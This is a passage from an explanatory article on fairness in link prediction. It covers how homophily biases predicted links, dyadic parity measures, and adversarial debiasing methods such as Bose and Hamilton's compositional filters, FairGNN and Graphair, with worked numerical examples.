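# Adversarial debiasing of node embeddings and the fairness of predicted links

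## What is link prediction, and what would make its results unfair?

Link prediction estimates which pairs of nodes in a network have a link missing from the data or will soon form one. Social networks use it to suggest contacts, as in LinkedIn's "People you may know" and Instagram's "Suggested for you" (Masrour, Wilson and colleagues, 2020, *Bursting the Filter Bubble*). Many modern systems turn every node into a vector, called its node embedding, and score a pair of nodes from their two vectors. People tend to befriend people like themselves, so a system that learns from existing friendships tends to give higher scores to pairs of the same gender, ethnicity or religion.

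Adversarial debiasing is one proposed remedy. Engineers train a second model, the adversary, to guess a trait such as gender from a person's embedding, and at the same time train the embeddings to make that guess fail. They hope that if gender can't be predicted from any embedding, the suggested links can't favour one pairing of genders over another. To judge whether that follows, we need to know how embeddings are turned into scores, and what would make a set of scores unfair when each score belongs to two people.

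### From a graph to a score

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. On a professional network, each node is a member, and each edge, or link, is a connection between two members. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes LinkedIn's graph, in which members also engage with posts, jobs, groups and companies, but members and their connections are enough to show the problem. Each member $u$ also has a sensitive attribute $a_u$, a property such as gender on which suggested connections should not depend. Papers mostly use attributes with two values, 0 and 1, partly because the available datasets record them that way.

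The encoder is the part of the model that produces the node embedding $z_u$. The simplest encoder is a lookup table with one row of numbers per member. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them directly.

Random-walk methods such as DeepWalk and node2vec also produce a table, but they fill it using random routes through the network. A program starts at a node, repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, and records the route. Training then makes the embeddings of nodes that appear near each other on the same route more similar. Two members with many mutual contacts therefore get similar vectors even if they have never connected.

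A graph neural network computes each embedding instead of storing it. In a typical layer, the network averages each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. With two layers, a node's embedding also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. The embedding can also include information from node features, such as a member's job title.

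A small example from *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), reproduced in an ICLR Blog Track commentary of the same title (2022), shows how the averaging affects group differences. Eight nodes have one number each. The four in one group have 12, 10, 10 and 8, and the four in the other have −12, −8, −10 and −10, so the group means are 20 apart. The node with 12 is linked to the three others in its group and to the node with −12, so its new value is (12 + 10 + 10 + 8 − 12) / 5 = 5.6. A node whose only neighbour is in its own group moves from 10 to 11. After one round of averaging, the group means are 12.3 apart. The links between the groups have narrowed the difference, but the sign of each node's value still shows which group it belongs to.

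Averaging can also create a difference between groups that wasn't there before. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a network where features start out evenly spread and most links stay inside a group. The nodes of each group then receive different information from their neighbours, so their embeddings differ by group.

The link scorer turns two embeddings into a score, usually by taking their dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) the dot product is 4, and for (1, 2) and (−2, 1) it is 0. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so 4 becomes 0.98 and 0 becomes 0.5. *Understanding the Design Principles of Link Prediction in Directed Settings* (2025) lists other scorers, including a dot product with a learned matrix between the vectors and a small neural network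 that takes the entry-by-entry products as input. The dot product is high when two long vectors point the same way, so if the embeddings of a group's members all point roughly the same way, the members will score highly with each other.

Training needs examples of links and of non-links. Links are easy. Non-links are a nuisance, because nearly every pair is one. The Oklahoma97 network, a university's social network that Li and colleagues use, has 3,111 people and 73,230 links, out of some 4.8 million possible pairs. So the usual recipe, as *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction* (2025) sets it out, takes all observed links $E^+$, draws an equally large random sample $E^-$ from the remaining pairs, and minimises

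$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E^+}\log \sigma(z_u^\top z_v)\;-\;\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E^-}\log\left(1-\sigma(z_u^\top z_v)\right).$$

The loss falls when linked pairs get scores near 1 and sampled non-links get scores near 0. To test the model, researchers hide some links during training, often a fifth, and check whether it ranks them above the non-links. The sampling is somewhat suspect because, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out, nobody observes the absence of a link, and the sample defines what absence means. Two members without a link may dislike each other or may never have met.

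### Homophily, and what recommendation does to it

The loss above doesn't contain the sensitive attribute anywhere. The attribute gets in through the links.

Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes with the same attribute. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) wrote the standard review of it. As Gueorgi Kossinets and Duncan Watts summarise it in a 2009 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, friends, spouses and colleagues resemble each other in race, age, gender and education more than random pairs do.

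The strength of homophily varies a lot between networks. In Oklahoma97, 1.92% of same-gender pairs are linked, compared with 1.11% of cross-gender pairs, a ratio of 1.73. In UNC28, a similar network from another university, the ratio is only 1.19. Li and colleagues also test on Cora, a citation network where nodes are papers and the "sensitive attribute" is the paper's subject, and there the ratio is nearly 20. Much of this literature relies on citation networks, where favoring links between papers on the same subject discriminates against nobody and homophily is far more extreme than in these gender data. Homophily can also change quickly. Masrour and colleagues computed modularity by gender for friendships at a Dutch secondary school. This measure is near zero when same-gender links are about as common as expected by chance. It was 0.30 in the 2003 snapshot and 0.02 in the 2004 one.

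A predictor can pick this up without access to gender. In *FairLP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran six algorithms on data from Google+, Facebook and the computer-science bibliography DBLP. All six were less accurate on cross-gender links in every network. One of them uses no embedding and only counts the neighbours that two people have in common, so the bias isn't specific to embeddings.

More recent work ties the effect to the graph itself. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 synthetic graphs for each of three settings: political opinion, friendship and co-authorship. They trained three ordinary predictors on these graphs, one based on random walks, one on matrix factorisation and one on a graph neural network. They could predict the fairness of a model's links almost perfectly from measurements of the graph. Homophily alone achieved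 81 to 97% of that predictive power. Other features of the graph, such as whether one group holds most of the well-connected positions, still mattered when they held homophily fixed.

When a member accepts a suggested contact, the new link also becomes training data for later suggestions. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's own characteristics and inclinations, from induced homophily, which comes from network structure and from algorithms that decide who sees whom. A single snapshot of a network isn't enough to tell them apart. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports simulations in which two recommenders, node2vec and collaborative filtering, kept raising the share of in-group links when both groups started out homophilous. With three other recommenders,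 which group gained in-group links depended on which was more homophilous at the start.

These networks were artificial, and it is less clear how much link suggestions are to blame for segregation in real ones. The sociologist Bas Hofstra attributes the segregation in his own study of Facebook largely to segregated offline life, because people mostly add friends they have already met. That seems right for friends from school, but it is less reassuring for professional contacts, where a suggestion is often meant to help people meet someone new. Masrour and colleagues give the example of a female software engineer whom a networking site seldom suggests to her male colleagues, even though most of the useful contacts in her profession are men.

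### A revealing embedding and an unfair score

There are two ways to check a trained model for bias, and they are easy to run together.

One test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to guess $a_u$ from $z_u$. If the probe does no better than chance, the embedding doesn't reveal its node's group, at least not to that kind of probe. This tests single nodes. Another test is to check whether two women, two men, and a woman and a man get similar scores on average. This test involves the groups of both endpoints, and it concerns what members experience, since they see suggestions, not embeddings.

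Testing the embeddings for bias can give a different result from testing the predicted links. If one entry of every embedding records gender, and the link scorer uses a learned matrix that gives this entry zero weight, a probe would predict gender perfectly, but the entry would have no effect on any score. Papers disagree about whether the reverse can happen, with unbiased embeddings producing biased scores. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, write that if a classifier can only guess at random from the embeddings, then the embeddings are fair and so is any task built on them. Masrour and colleagues had already warned that an adversary working on single nodes may leave same-group links favoured in a homophilous network. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, say that fair node embeddings do not translate into fair link prediction.

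### Measuring the gap

Li and colleagues' 2021 paper supplied what has become the standard definition. Call a pair same-group if $a_u = a_v$ and cross-group otherwise, and let $s(u,v)$ be the score. Dyadic fairness ("dyad" is just a word for pair) requires scores to be independent of whether the pair is same-group or cross-group. The dyadic parity gap measures the departure from this in the averages:

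$$\Delta_{DP} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[s(u,v)\mid a_u = a_v] - \mathbb{E}[s(u,v)\mid a_u \neq a_v]\,\Big|.$$

If the system makes yes-or-no predictions, the averages become rates of predicted links.

The formula does not account for which links are real, but two further gaps do. The gap among true links makes the same comparison using only pairs that have a link, and dyadic equal opportunity holds when this gap is zero. The gap among true non-links uses only pairs without a link. Equalized odds for pairs requires both gaps to be zero, and Spinelli and colleagues report the larger of the two. The abbreviation "EO" can cause confusion when comparing papers, because it means equalized odds in *FairDrop* but equal opportunity in *k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026).

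A made-up network makes the differences concrete. It has four women, A, B, C and D, and four men, W, X, Y and Z. The true links are:

- among the women: A–B, B–C and C–D
- among the men: W–X, W–Y, W–Z, X–Y and Y–Z
- between women and men: A–X, B–Y, C–Z and D–W

Suppose a model scores all 28 pairs and predicts ten links. It correctly predicts A–B, all five links between men, and the cross-gender link A–X. Its other three predictions, A–W, B–W and D–Y, are cross-gender links that don't exist.

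| Pair type | Pairs | True links | Predicted links | Predicted and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman–woman | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Man–man | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman–man | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The model predicts links for 6 of the 12 same-group pairs (0.50) and 4 of the 16 cross-group pairs (0.25), so the dyadic parity gap is 0.25. It finds 6 of the 8 true same-group links (0.75) but only 1 of the 4 true cross-group links (0.25), a gap of 0.50. It wrongly predicts links for none of the 4 unlinked same-group pairs and 3 of the 12 unlinked cross-group pairs, a gap of 0.25 in the opposite direction. Spinelli and colleagues' equalized-odds figure would be 0.50.

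The parity gap is only half the gap among true links because wrong predictions count towards parity as much as right ones. If the model predicted four more cross-group links, all wrong, the parity gap would drop to zero, but the model would still miss three of the four real links between women and men. The ICLR Blog Track's commentary raises the same concern about a model that predicts same-group and cross-group links at equal rates, but predicts the same-group links accurately and the cross-group links at random.

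The measures also give different results for a perfect predictor. A model that predicted exactly the twelve true links would have no gap among true links or among non-links, but its parity gap would be 8/12 − 4/16, or about 0.42, because the network is homophilous. Parity over all pairs in such a network would require predictions that depart from the existing pattern of links. Requiring that may well be right if the pattern comes from exclusion, but it isn't obviously right in every network.

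### Three ways to group the pairs

The comparisons so far group woman–woman pairs with man–man pairs. Masrour and colleagues call this mixed dyadic protection. They also describe subgroup protection, which keeps every pair type separate. With a binary attribute, the types are 0-0, 0-1 and 1-1, and with $k$ groups there are $k(k+1)/2$ types. The subgroup gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. In the example, the rates are 1/6 for two women, 5/6 for two men and 1/4 for a woman and a man, so the subgroup gap is 0.67, more than double the mixed gap.

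Spinelli and colleagues add a third option, group protection, which uses the original groups of people. It counts each pair twice, once for the group of each endpoint. A woman–woman pair counts twice for women, and a woman–man pair counts once for women and once for men. Women have 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 predicted link-ends out of a possible 28, and men have 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 out of 28. The rates are 0.21 and 0.50, a gap of 0.29. Mixed grouping suits a concern about segregation, while group protection is closer to a concern that women get fewer suggested contacts overall, whoever those contacts are.

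The choice of grouping matters just as much on real data. For the same ordinary graph neural network on Cora, which has seven subject categories, Spinelli and colleagues measured a parity gap of 53.5 percentage points with mixed grouping, 13.6 with group grouping and 88.3 with subgroup grouping.

Coding the grouping correctly is apparently not trivial either. In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the experiments of Mattos and colleagues. They found that the released program computed parity from the attribute of only one endpoint, so it did not compare same-group with cross-group pairs.

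A parity gap also depends on the candidate set, the pairs that a system scores. A social network won't score every pair of members. It might score friends of friends, and Marey, Viard and Laclau note that LinkedIn sorts its suggestions by distance in the network. Test sets are selective too. Oldenburg and colleagues sampled their non-links so that the mix of pair types matched the mix among true links. A perfect predictor has a parity gap of zero over the whole of such a set, because true links make up the same share of every pair type. The perfect predictor's gap was 0.42 over all 28 pairs of the made-up network.

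## How does an adversary remove a sensitive attribute from node embeddings?

Deleting the gender column from a dataset often leaves gender predictable from the other columns. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) addressed this with adversarial training on census and hospital records, where the sensitive attributes were gender and race. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proved that the success of the best possible adversary limits how differently any later classifier can treat the two groups. *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) applied the method to graphs.

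A census record has one outcome to predict, such as income, whereas a node in a graph has thousands or millions of possible links, each involving another node. Bose and Hamilton constrained the embeddings instead of the links.

### One filter for each attribute

Bose and Hamilton imagine a button on a film site labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They argue that a user who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender. This means the score of every possible link from user $u$ should be independent of the sensitive attribute $a_u$. Enforcing this separately for each link is infeasible when there are millions, so Bose and Hamilton instead require the embedding $z_u$ to be independent of $a_u$. They argue that this makes all of the user's link scores independent of $a_u$, as long as the link scorer's only information about the user is $z_u$.

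Independence is a somewhat weaker guarantee than the button's. It means that women's and men's embeddings have the same distribution across the population, but it doesn't determine what the site would have shown a particular woman if she had been a man.

Users may also want different things ignored. One may object to the use of her gender, another to the use of his age and occupation. With ten attributes there are 1,024 possible requests, far too many to train a model for each. So Bose and Hamilton train one encoder and add a filter for each attribute. A filter $f_k$ is a small neural network that takes in an embedding and puts out another of the same length, ideally without any information about attribute $k$. If a user wants the set of attributes $S$ ignored, the system runs the embedding through the filters for those attributes and averages the results:

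$$z_u^S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k(z_u).$$

Averaging seems odd at first because it could bring gender back at half strength. The gender filter may remove gender, but nothing obvious would make the age filter remove it too. Suppose the first entry of the embedding is 2 for women and −2 for men, the gender filter sets it to 0, and the age filter leaves it unchanged. The average is then 1 for women and −1 for men, so gender is as easy to read as before.

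The adversaries prevent one filter from leaking an attribute that another removes, because they work on the average of the filters' outputs, $z_u^S$. Each attribute has its own adversary $D_k$ (Bose and Hamilton call it a discriminator), a classifier that takes $z_u^S$ and outputs a probability for each value of the attribute. When $S$ contains both gender and age, any gender information that passes through the age filter helps the gender adversary predict gender, so training changes the age filter too. As a result, the age filter probably removes more than it needs to when used alone. It works the same way whether or not the gender filter is also in use, so unless the filters' outputs happen to cancel out the gender information, it has to remove gender every time. Somebody who asks the site to ignore only their age may lose information about gender as well.

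For this to work, training has to cover many combinations of filters. At every iteration, the program includes each attribute in $S$ independently with probability 1/2. Bose and Hamilton call the result a binary mask. They hope that filters trained this way will also work in combinations that did not occur during training.

### The loss and the alternating updates

For a training link that starts at user $u$, the loss has two parts:

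$$L = L_{\text{edge}} + \lambda \sum_{k\in S} \log D_k\big(z_u^S, a_u^k\big).$$

The first part is an ordinary link loss. In the second part, $D_k(z_u^S, a_u^k)$ is the probability that the adversary gives to the user's true value of attribute $k$. If the adversary gives 0.9 to the true gender, the logarithm is −0.11. If it gives 0.5, the logarithm is −0.69. A less successful adversary therefore means a lower loss. (The formula printed in the paper adds up the logarithms for every possible value of the attribute, not just the true one. That is presumably a slip, since an adversary trained on that sum would do best by ignoring the embedding.)

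The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy. Bose and Hamilton generally used $\lambda = 1000$. With this value, reducing the probability the adversary assigns to the true attribute value from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loss by almost 600, so hiding the attribute takes precedence over fitting the links whenever the adversary can detect the attribute in the embeddings.

The encoder and the adversaries need opposite changes to $L$, which makes this a min-max problem:

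$$\min_{\text{encoder, filters}}\ \max_{D_1,\dots,D_K}\ L.$$

Training alternates between two kinds of step. In one, the program freezes the adversaries and adjusts the encoder and filters to lower $L$. In the other, it freezes the encoder and filters and adjusts the adversaries to raise $L$. Since $L_{\text{edge}}$ doesn't depend on the adversaries, they can raise $L$ only by getting better at guessing. Bose and Hamilton took five adversary steps for every encoder step because they found that otherwise the adversary gave the encoder too little to learn from.

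Edwards and Storkey had already found that an adversary gives the encoder little guidance if it is too weak or too strong. A weak adversary's mistakes carry no information about where the attribute is encoded, and small changes to the encoder barely affect a strong adversary's success. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. Instead of alternating updates, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, updated everything at once and reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reached the encoder.

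### Why the ideal embedding carries no information about the attribute

Suppose a population is half women and half men, and its embeddings form two clusters. The first cluster contains 80% of the women and 20% of the men, and the second contains the rest. The best adversary learns these proportions, so it assigns a probability of 0.8 to "woman" for anyone in the first cluster. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. If training rearranges the embeddings so that each cluster is half women, the best adversary assigns 0.5 to "woman" for everyone, and the average drops to ln 0.5, or −0.69. No encoder can push the best adversary's average lower, because an adversary can always ignore the embedding and assign 0.5.

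The same holds for any distribution of embeddings. For the best possible adversary,

$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(z,a)\big] = -H(a\mid z) = I(z;a) - H(a).$$

Here $H(a)$ is the entropy of the attribute, the uncertainty about it before seeing the embedding, and $H(a\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The encoder can't change $H(a)$, which depends only on the sizes of the groups. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information $I(z;a)$, which is zero exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent. Making the best adversary as bad as possible is therefore the same as minimising the mutual information, which falls from 0.19 to 0 in the example. Xie and colleagues derive their equilibrium in this form, with the encoder maximising the remaining uncertainty about the attribute against an optimal adversary.

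Bose and Hamilton state a theorem that the mutual information between $z_u$ and $a_u$ goes to zero as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. They take the proof from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced image generators that learn by fooling a classifier. Bose and Hamilton have the classifier separate the two values of a sensitive attribute instead of real and generated images.

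The theorem needs strong assumptions. The encoder and the adversary must have enough capacity to represent whatever function is required. The adversary must also reach its optimum for the encoder it faces, which trained adversaries often fail to do. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence for training that adjusts the probability distribution directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights, and they acknowledge that they have no guarantee for that case.

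Even if every assumption holds, the encoder in Bose and Hamilton's setting can make the groups match by giving all users the same embedding. No adversary can then do better than guess from each group's share of the population, and the mutual information is zero. In image generation, the real images are fixed, so the generator can match them only by producing equally varied images. Here the encoder moves both groups. Edwards and Storkey pointed out this trivial solution in 2015, and Bose and Hamilton mention it too. On a social network, a constant embedding would be useless, but it would give every pair the same dot product and therefore a dyadic parity gap of zero.

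Only the link loss prevents this outcome, and it becomes irrelevant as $\lambda \to \infty$. In practice $\lambda$ is finite, and the result depends on how much the two goals conflict. Xie and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the attribute is irrelevant to the task. The lighting in a photograph is unrelated to whose face it shows, so a face recogniser loses no accuracy by discarding information about lighting, and may even improve. In the second, the attribute helps with prediction. Gender can help a model predict savings or credit ratings from historical data because the data contain existing biases, so the model must give up some accuracy or some invariance. A homophilous network looks more like the second situation, since people's genders help to predict who is linked to whom.

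Invariance is worth this drawback because it also protects against classifiers that nobody has trained yet. Madras and colleagues imagine an organisation that sells vectors to customers whose intentions it can't check. Suppose one customer's classifier approves 70% of men and 50% of women. An adversary could copy that classifier and guess "man" for everybody it approves. It would be right about 70% of the men and 50% of the women, which sum to 20 points more than random guessing would achieve. The best adversary does at least this well, so if it does no better than chance, no classifier that uses the vectors can have a gap in approval rates. Madras and colleagues conclude that the adversary should be as strong as possible, because a weak one could miss a gap that a customer's classifier would produce. The classifier in this argument takes one person's vector at a time, whereas a link scorer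 takes two.

### What Bose and Hamilton found

Bose and Hamilton tested their method on three datasets in 2019. For each one, they trained the encoder, filters and adversaries together, then tested the embeddings with a probe that had the same architecture as the adversary.

The first dataset, MovieLens-1M, contains a million film ratings by 6,040 users, along with each user's gender, age group and occupation. Users and films are nodes, and a rating is a link between them. The encoder is a lookup table, and the link scorer predicts which rating a user will give.

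AUC measures how well the probe predicts gender. It is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen member of one gender above a randomly chosen member of the other, and chance is 0.5. For age and occupation, the measure is the micro-averaged F1 score, which here equals the share of users the probe classifies correctly.

| Attribute | No adversary | Adversary for this attribute only | All three adversaries | Always guessing the largest group |
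|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age (F1) | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation (F1) | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

With all three adversaries, the probe did barely better than chance on gender, and slightly worse on age and occupation than always guessing the largest group. The occupation result isn't very informative, because even the ordinary embeddings revealed little about occupation.

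The predicted ratings became less accurate. Their root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and the actual rating, rose by about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, although Bose and Hamilton describe the loss of accuracy on MovieLens and Reddit as roughly 10%. Higher values of $\lambda$ made gender harder to predict from the embeddings and the predicted ratings less accurate.

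It is hard to judge from these numbers how much information about users' tastes the embeddings kept. A recommender that ignored the user and always predicted a film's average rating would also be perfectly invariant, so its error would be the natural baseline for the 1.01. Bose and Hamilton compare their model only with one without an adversary and with models that have an adversary for a single attribute.

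In those single-attribute models, training against one attribute sometimes hid another about as well as targeting that other attribute directly. Training against an age adversary lowered the AUC for gender to 0.541, almost as far as training against a gender adversary did. Training against an occupation adversary hid age slightly better than training against an age adversary, with an F1 score of 0.321 compared with 0.333. Bose and Hamilton attribute results like these to correlations between the attributes, and students do tend to be young. But heavy adversarial training may instead remove much of what an embedding contains about a user, whichever attribute it targets. The rise in rating error would fit that explanation.

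The adversaries worked less well on the second dataset. Freebase15k-237 is a knowledge graph, in which nodes are entities such as people and links are facts about them. It has no sensitive attributes in the usual sense, so Bose and Hamilton treated the three most common type labels, such as whether an entity is an award nominee, as sensitive. A probe predicted the first label with an AUC of 0.97 without an adversary and 0.77 after training with all three adversaries. The AUC for the other two labels fell from 0.99 to 0.79 and from 0.98 to 0.81. The mean rank, which is the average position of the correct answer in the model's list of candidates, worsened from 285 to 542.

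Most of the removal on Freebase did much less damage to the ranking than that. Models with separate adversaries had already brought the AUCs down to between 0.81 and 0.82, with a mean rank of 320. Joint training lowered the AUCs by at most another 0.05 and worsened the mean rank by another 222 places. Bose and Hamilton weren't surprised that the labels were hard to remove, since which facts are true of an entity presumably depends a lot on what kind of thing it is. This is a fairly pure case of the second situation Xie and colleagues describe.

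The third dataset covers one month of comments on Reddit, with 366,797 users and about 18,000 communities. A link means a user commented in a community at least once. Reddit users don't publish their gender, so Bose and Hamilton drew ten popular communities at random and treated whether a user had commented in each one as a sensitive attribute. They report that the attributes became nearly impossible to predict, while accuracy in predicting links fell by roughly 10%. The joint model removed less information about the attributes than separately trained models did, unlike on MovieLens.

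They also tested the random masks on Reddit, withholding 10% of the attribute combinations during training and then evaluating the filters on those. The probe's AUC was only 0.025 worse than on combinations seen in training. In a further test with 20 to 50 sensitive communities, the average AUC on withheld combinations stayed between 0.52 and 0.57. So the filters seem to work in combinations that training didn't cover, at least for attributes of this kind.

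### The one test on predictions

Nearly all of these results concern how well a probe can predict a sensitive attribute from an embedding. Bose and Hamilton recognized that this doesn't show whether the predictions themselves become less biased, so they added one measure of that, for MovieLens only. For each film, they computed the absolute difference between the average rating predicted for men and the average predicted for women. If a model predicts an average of 4.1 stars for women and 3.6 for men, the difference is 0.5. They averaged these differences over all films and called the result prediction bias. They also calculated prediction bias for age and occupation.

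Adversarial training greatly reduced prediction bias, and the joint version reduced it more than a single adversary did. This is evidence that invariant embeddings lead to more equal predictions. As with the probe, though, the result has to be interpreted together with the rating error, because a recommender that ignored its users would have no prediction bias.

The links in this test connect users to films, and only the users have a sensitive attribute, so MovieLens has no same-gender or cross-gender pairs from which to compute a dyadic parity gap. Prediction bias instead compares the two groups of users on the same film. It therefore concerns one person's attribute, much like the approval rates in Madras and colleagues' argument. That suits the button on the film site, but it doesn't tell us what would happen on a network that suggests people to each other, where both ends of a link have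 a gender.

### Later designs

Several later methods kept the adversary and changed other parts of the design, but hardly any were tested on links between people. The early 2023 version of the survey by Dong and colleagues lists five adversarial methods for fairness between groups. It puts three under recommendation (including Bose and Hamilton's), one under node classification and one under influence maximization. The only adversarial method it puts under link prediction is Masrour and colleagues' method, which also rewires edges.

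*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) presents FairGNN, a node classification method designed for networks where few people disclose the sensitive attribute. An adversary can't learn to guess gender without examples of people whose gender is known. FairGNN therefore first trains a separate graph neural network, the estimator, on the few known cases and uses it to guess the attribute for everyone else. The adversary then trains on these guesses. This is a little awkward because the system is meant to disregard the attribute but first infers it for people who chose not to share it.

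The estimator works because of homophily. One of Dai and Wang's datasets is a sample of 67,797 users from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with the user's region as the sensitive attribute. More than 95% of links join users from the same region. With the regions of just 200 users, the estimator reached an AUC of 0.80.

Dai and Wang prove that training an adversary on partly wrong labels can still work, as long as the estimator that assigns the labels is better than random. Suppose that 80% of the users whom the estimator labels "north" really live in the north, and so do 30% of those it labels "south". If $N$ and $S$ are the distributions of northern and southern embeddings, then the embeddings in the first group have the distribution $0.8N + 0.2S$, and those in the second have the distribution $0.3N + 0.7S$. If the adversary can't tell the groups apart, these two distributions are equal,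 which is possible only if $N = S$.

The proof also assumes that, among people who truly live in the same region, the estimator's mistakes are independent of their embeddings. Dai and Wang consider this generally true because the estimator and the encoder share no parameters. That isn't very convincing, since both networks take the same graph as input. A northerner with mostly southern friends is more likely to get the wrong label and to have an embedding that resembles a southerner's.

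Because adversarial training can be unstable, FairGNN also penalizes covariance between the estimated attribute and the predicted label. On the Pokec sample, the task was to predict a user's field of work. An ordinary graph neural network gave the positive label at rates that differed by 9.9 percentage points between regions. The difference was 3.8 points for a network that used the same features without the graph. FairGNN reduced the difference to 0.9 points, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 70.0%. Bose and Hamilton's method, with the same 200 known regions, left a difference of 3.1 points and had an accuracy of 65.9%, but it doesn't use node features, so the two methods aren't closely comparable.

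Some of FairGNN's improvement comes from the covariance penalty. When Dai and Wang removed either the penalty or the adversary, the difference between regions was clearly larger than with both, though still smaller than with no safeguard. They tested only node classification. The penalty applies to a label predicted for one person, so to use FairGNN for links, one would first have to decide which person's attribute, or which combination of the two, the score should not vary with.

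The influence maximization method addresses a different task, choosing a few people to receive a message first so that it spreads to as many others as possible. Khajehnejad, Asgharian Rezaei and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Graph Embeddings for Fair Influence Maximization over Social Networks*, wanted the message to reach the same share of each group. Their encoder compresses each node's list of links into an embedding. A decoder must be able to rebuild the list from that embedding, so the encoder cannot give every node the same one. The adversary assigns each embedding a number and is trained to widen the gap between the two groups' averages, while the encoder is trained to narrow it.

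They then divide the embeddings into clusters and pick the first recipients near the centres, where members of both groups should be nearby once the groups are mixed in the embedding space. On a Facebook network of students at Rice University, with 97 students aged 18 or 19 and 344 aged 20, this narrowed the gap between the shares of the two age groups reached without lowering the total. The rule for picking recipients also takes group membership into account, so the adversary may not be responsible for all of the improvement. Khajehnejad and colleagues measured only how far messages spread. They did not test link prediction or node classification, although they suggest node classification as a future use.

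The last design, Graphair, changes the graph as well as the embeddings. Earlier methods edited graphs for fairness using fixed rules. In *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations*, Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object that such rules presuppose what a fair graph looks like, which can differ a lot between settings. Graphair instead uses a neural network that learns which links to add or drop and which node features to blank out. An encoder embeds the edited graph, and an adversary predicts the attribute from the embeddings. Training adjusts the editing network and the encoder together to make the adversary fail.

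Without other constraints, the editing network could succeed by deleting everything informative, which would be equivalent to the constant embedding. To discourage this, one further loss term penalises edited graphs that differ too much from the original, and another rewards embeddings that agree between the two graphs. Ling and colleagues made their claims about node classification. The *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) checked those claims and also applied Graphair to link prediction.

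## When does removing the attribute from every node also make links fair?

Under the right conditions, invariance makes links between two people fair as well, and by a stricter standard than dyadic parity.

### From one endpoint to two

Bose and Hamilton's argument covers one endpoint. For a fixed node $v$, such as a film, user $u$'s score depends only on $z_u$, so if $z_u$ is independent of $a_u$, women and men get the same distribution of scores, whatever the form of the scorer. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves more generally that if a representation satisfies demographic parity, so does the output of any algorithm that uses it.

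Let $v$ be a woman on a social network. The argument still applies, so her scores with other women have the same distribution as her scores with men. That rules out a preference for her own group, but scores between two men might still be higher than scores between two women. To rule this out, we have to apply invariance again, this time to $v$.

Suppose we draw $u$ and $v$ independently and uniformly at random from all members. Under exact invariance, embeddings have the same distribution $P$ among women as among men. So $z_u$ and $z_v$ are independent draws from $P$ whether the pair is two women, two men, or a woman and a man. The scorer gets the same distribution of inputs for every pair type, so its scores have the same distribution too.

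For example, let 30% of the women and 30% of the men have the vector $x$, and everyone else the vector $y$. In every pair type, both people have $x$ in 9% of pairs, both have $y$ in 49%, and they differ in the other 42%. Every pair type therefore gets the same average score, however complicated the scorer is. Applying a threshold or a ranking to the scores doesn't introduce a difference either. If a site recommended the top 1% of all pairs, breaking ties at random, each pair type's expected share of the recommendations would equal its share of all pairs.

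This meets the requirement in *DeBayes* (2020) that a link's predicted probability be independent of the attributes of both end nodes. *DeBayes* therefore measures departures from this independence with the subgroup gap, not the dyadic parity gap.

The argument doesn't depend on the links in the training data, so it holds however homophilous they are. But homophily does make invariance reduce accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a tradeoff between matching the groups' representations and keeping errors low in both groups. The same tradeoff applies to same-gender and cross-gender pairs. In Oklahoma97, 1.92% of same-gender pairs and 1.11% of cross-gender pairs are friends. A model that predicts links for 1.11% of both types must miss at least 42% of the same-gender friendships. If it predicts links for 1.92% of both, at least 42% of its predicted cross-gender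 links must be wrong.

### When some information remains

Trained embeddings are rarely exactly invariant to the attribute, but a small leak can't cause a large fairness gap in the predicted links as long as the pairs are still drawn independently and uniformly.

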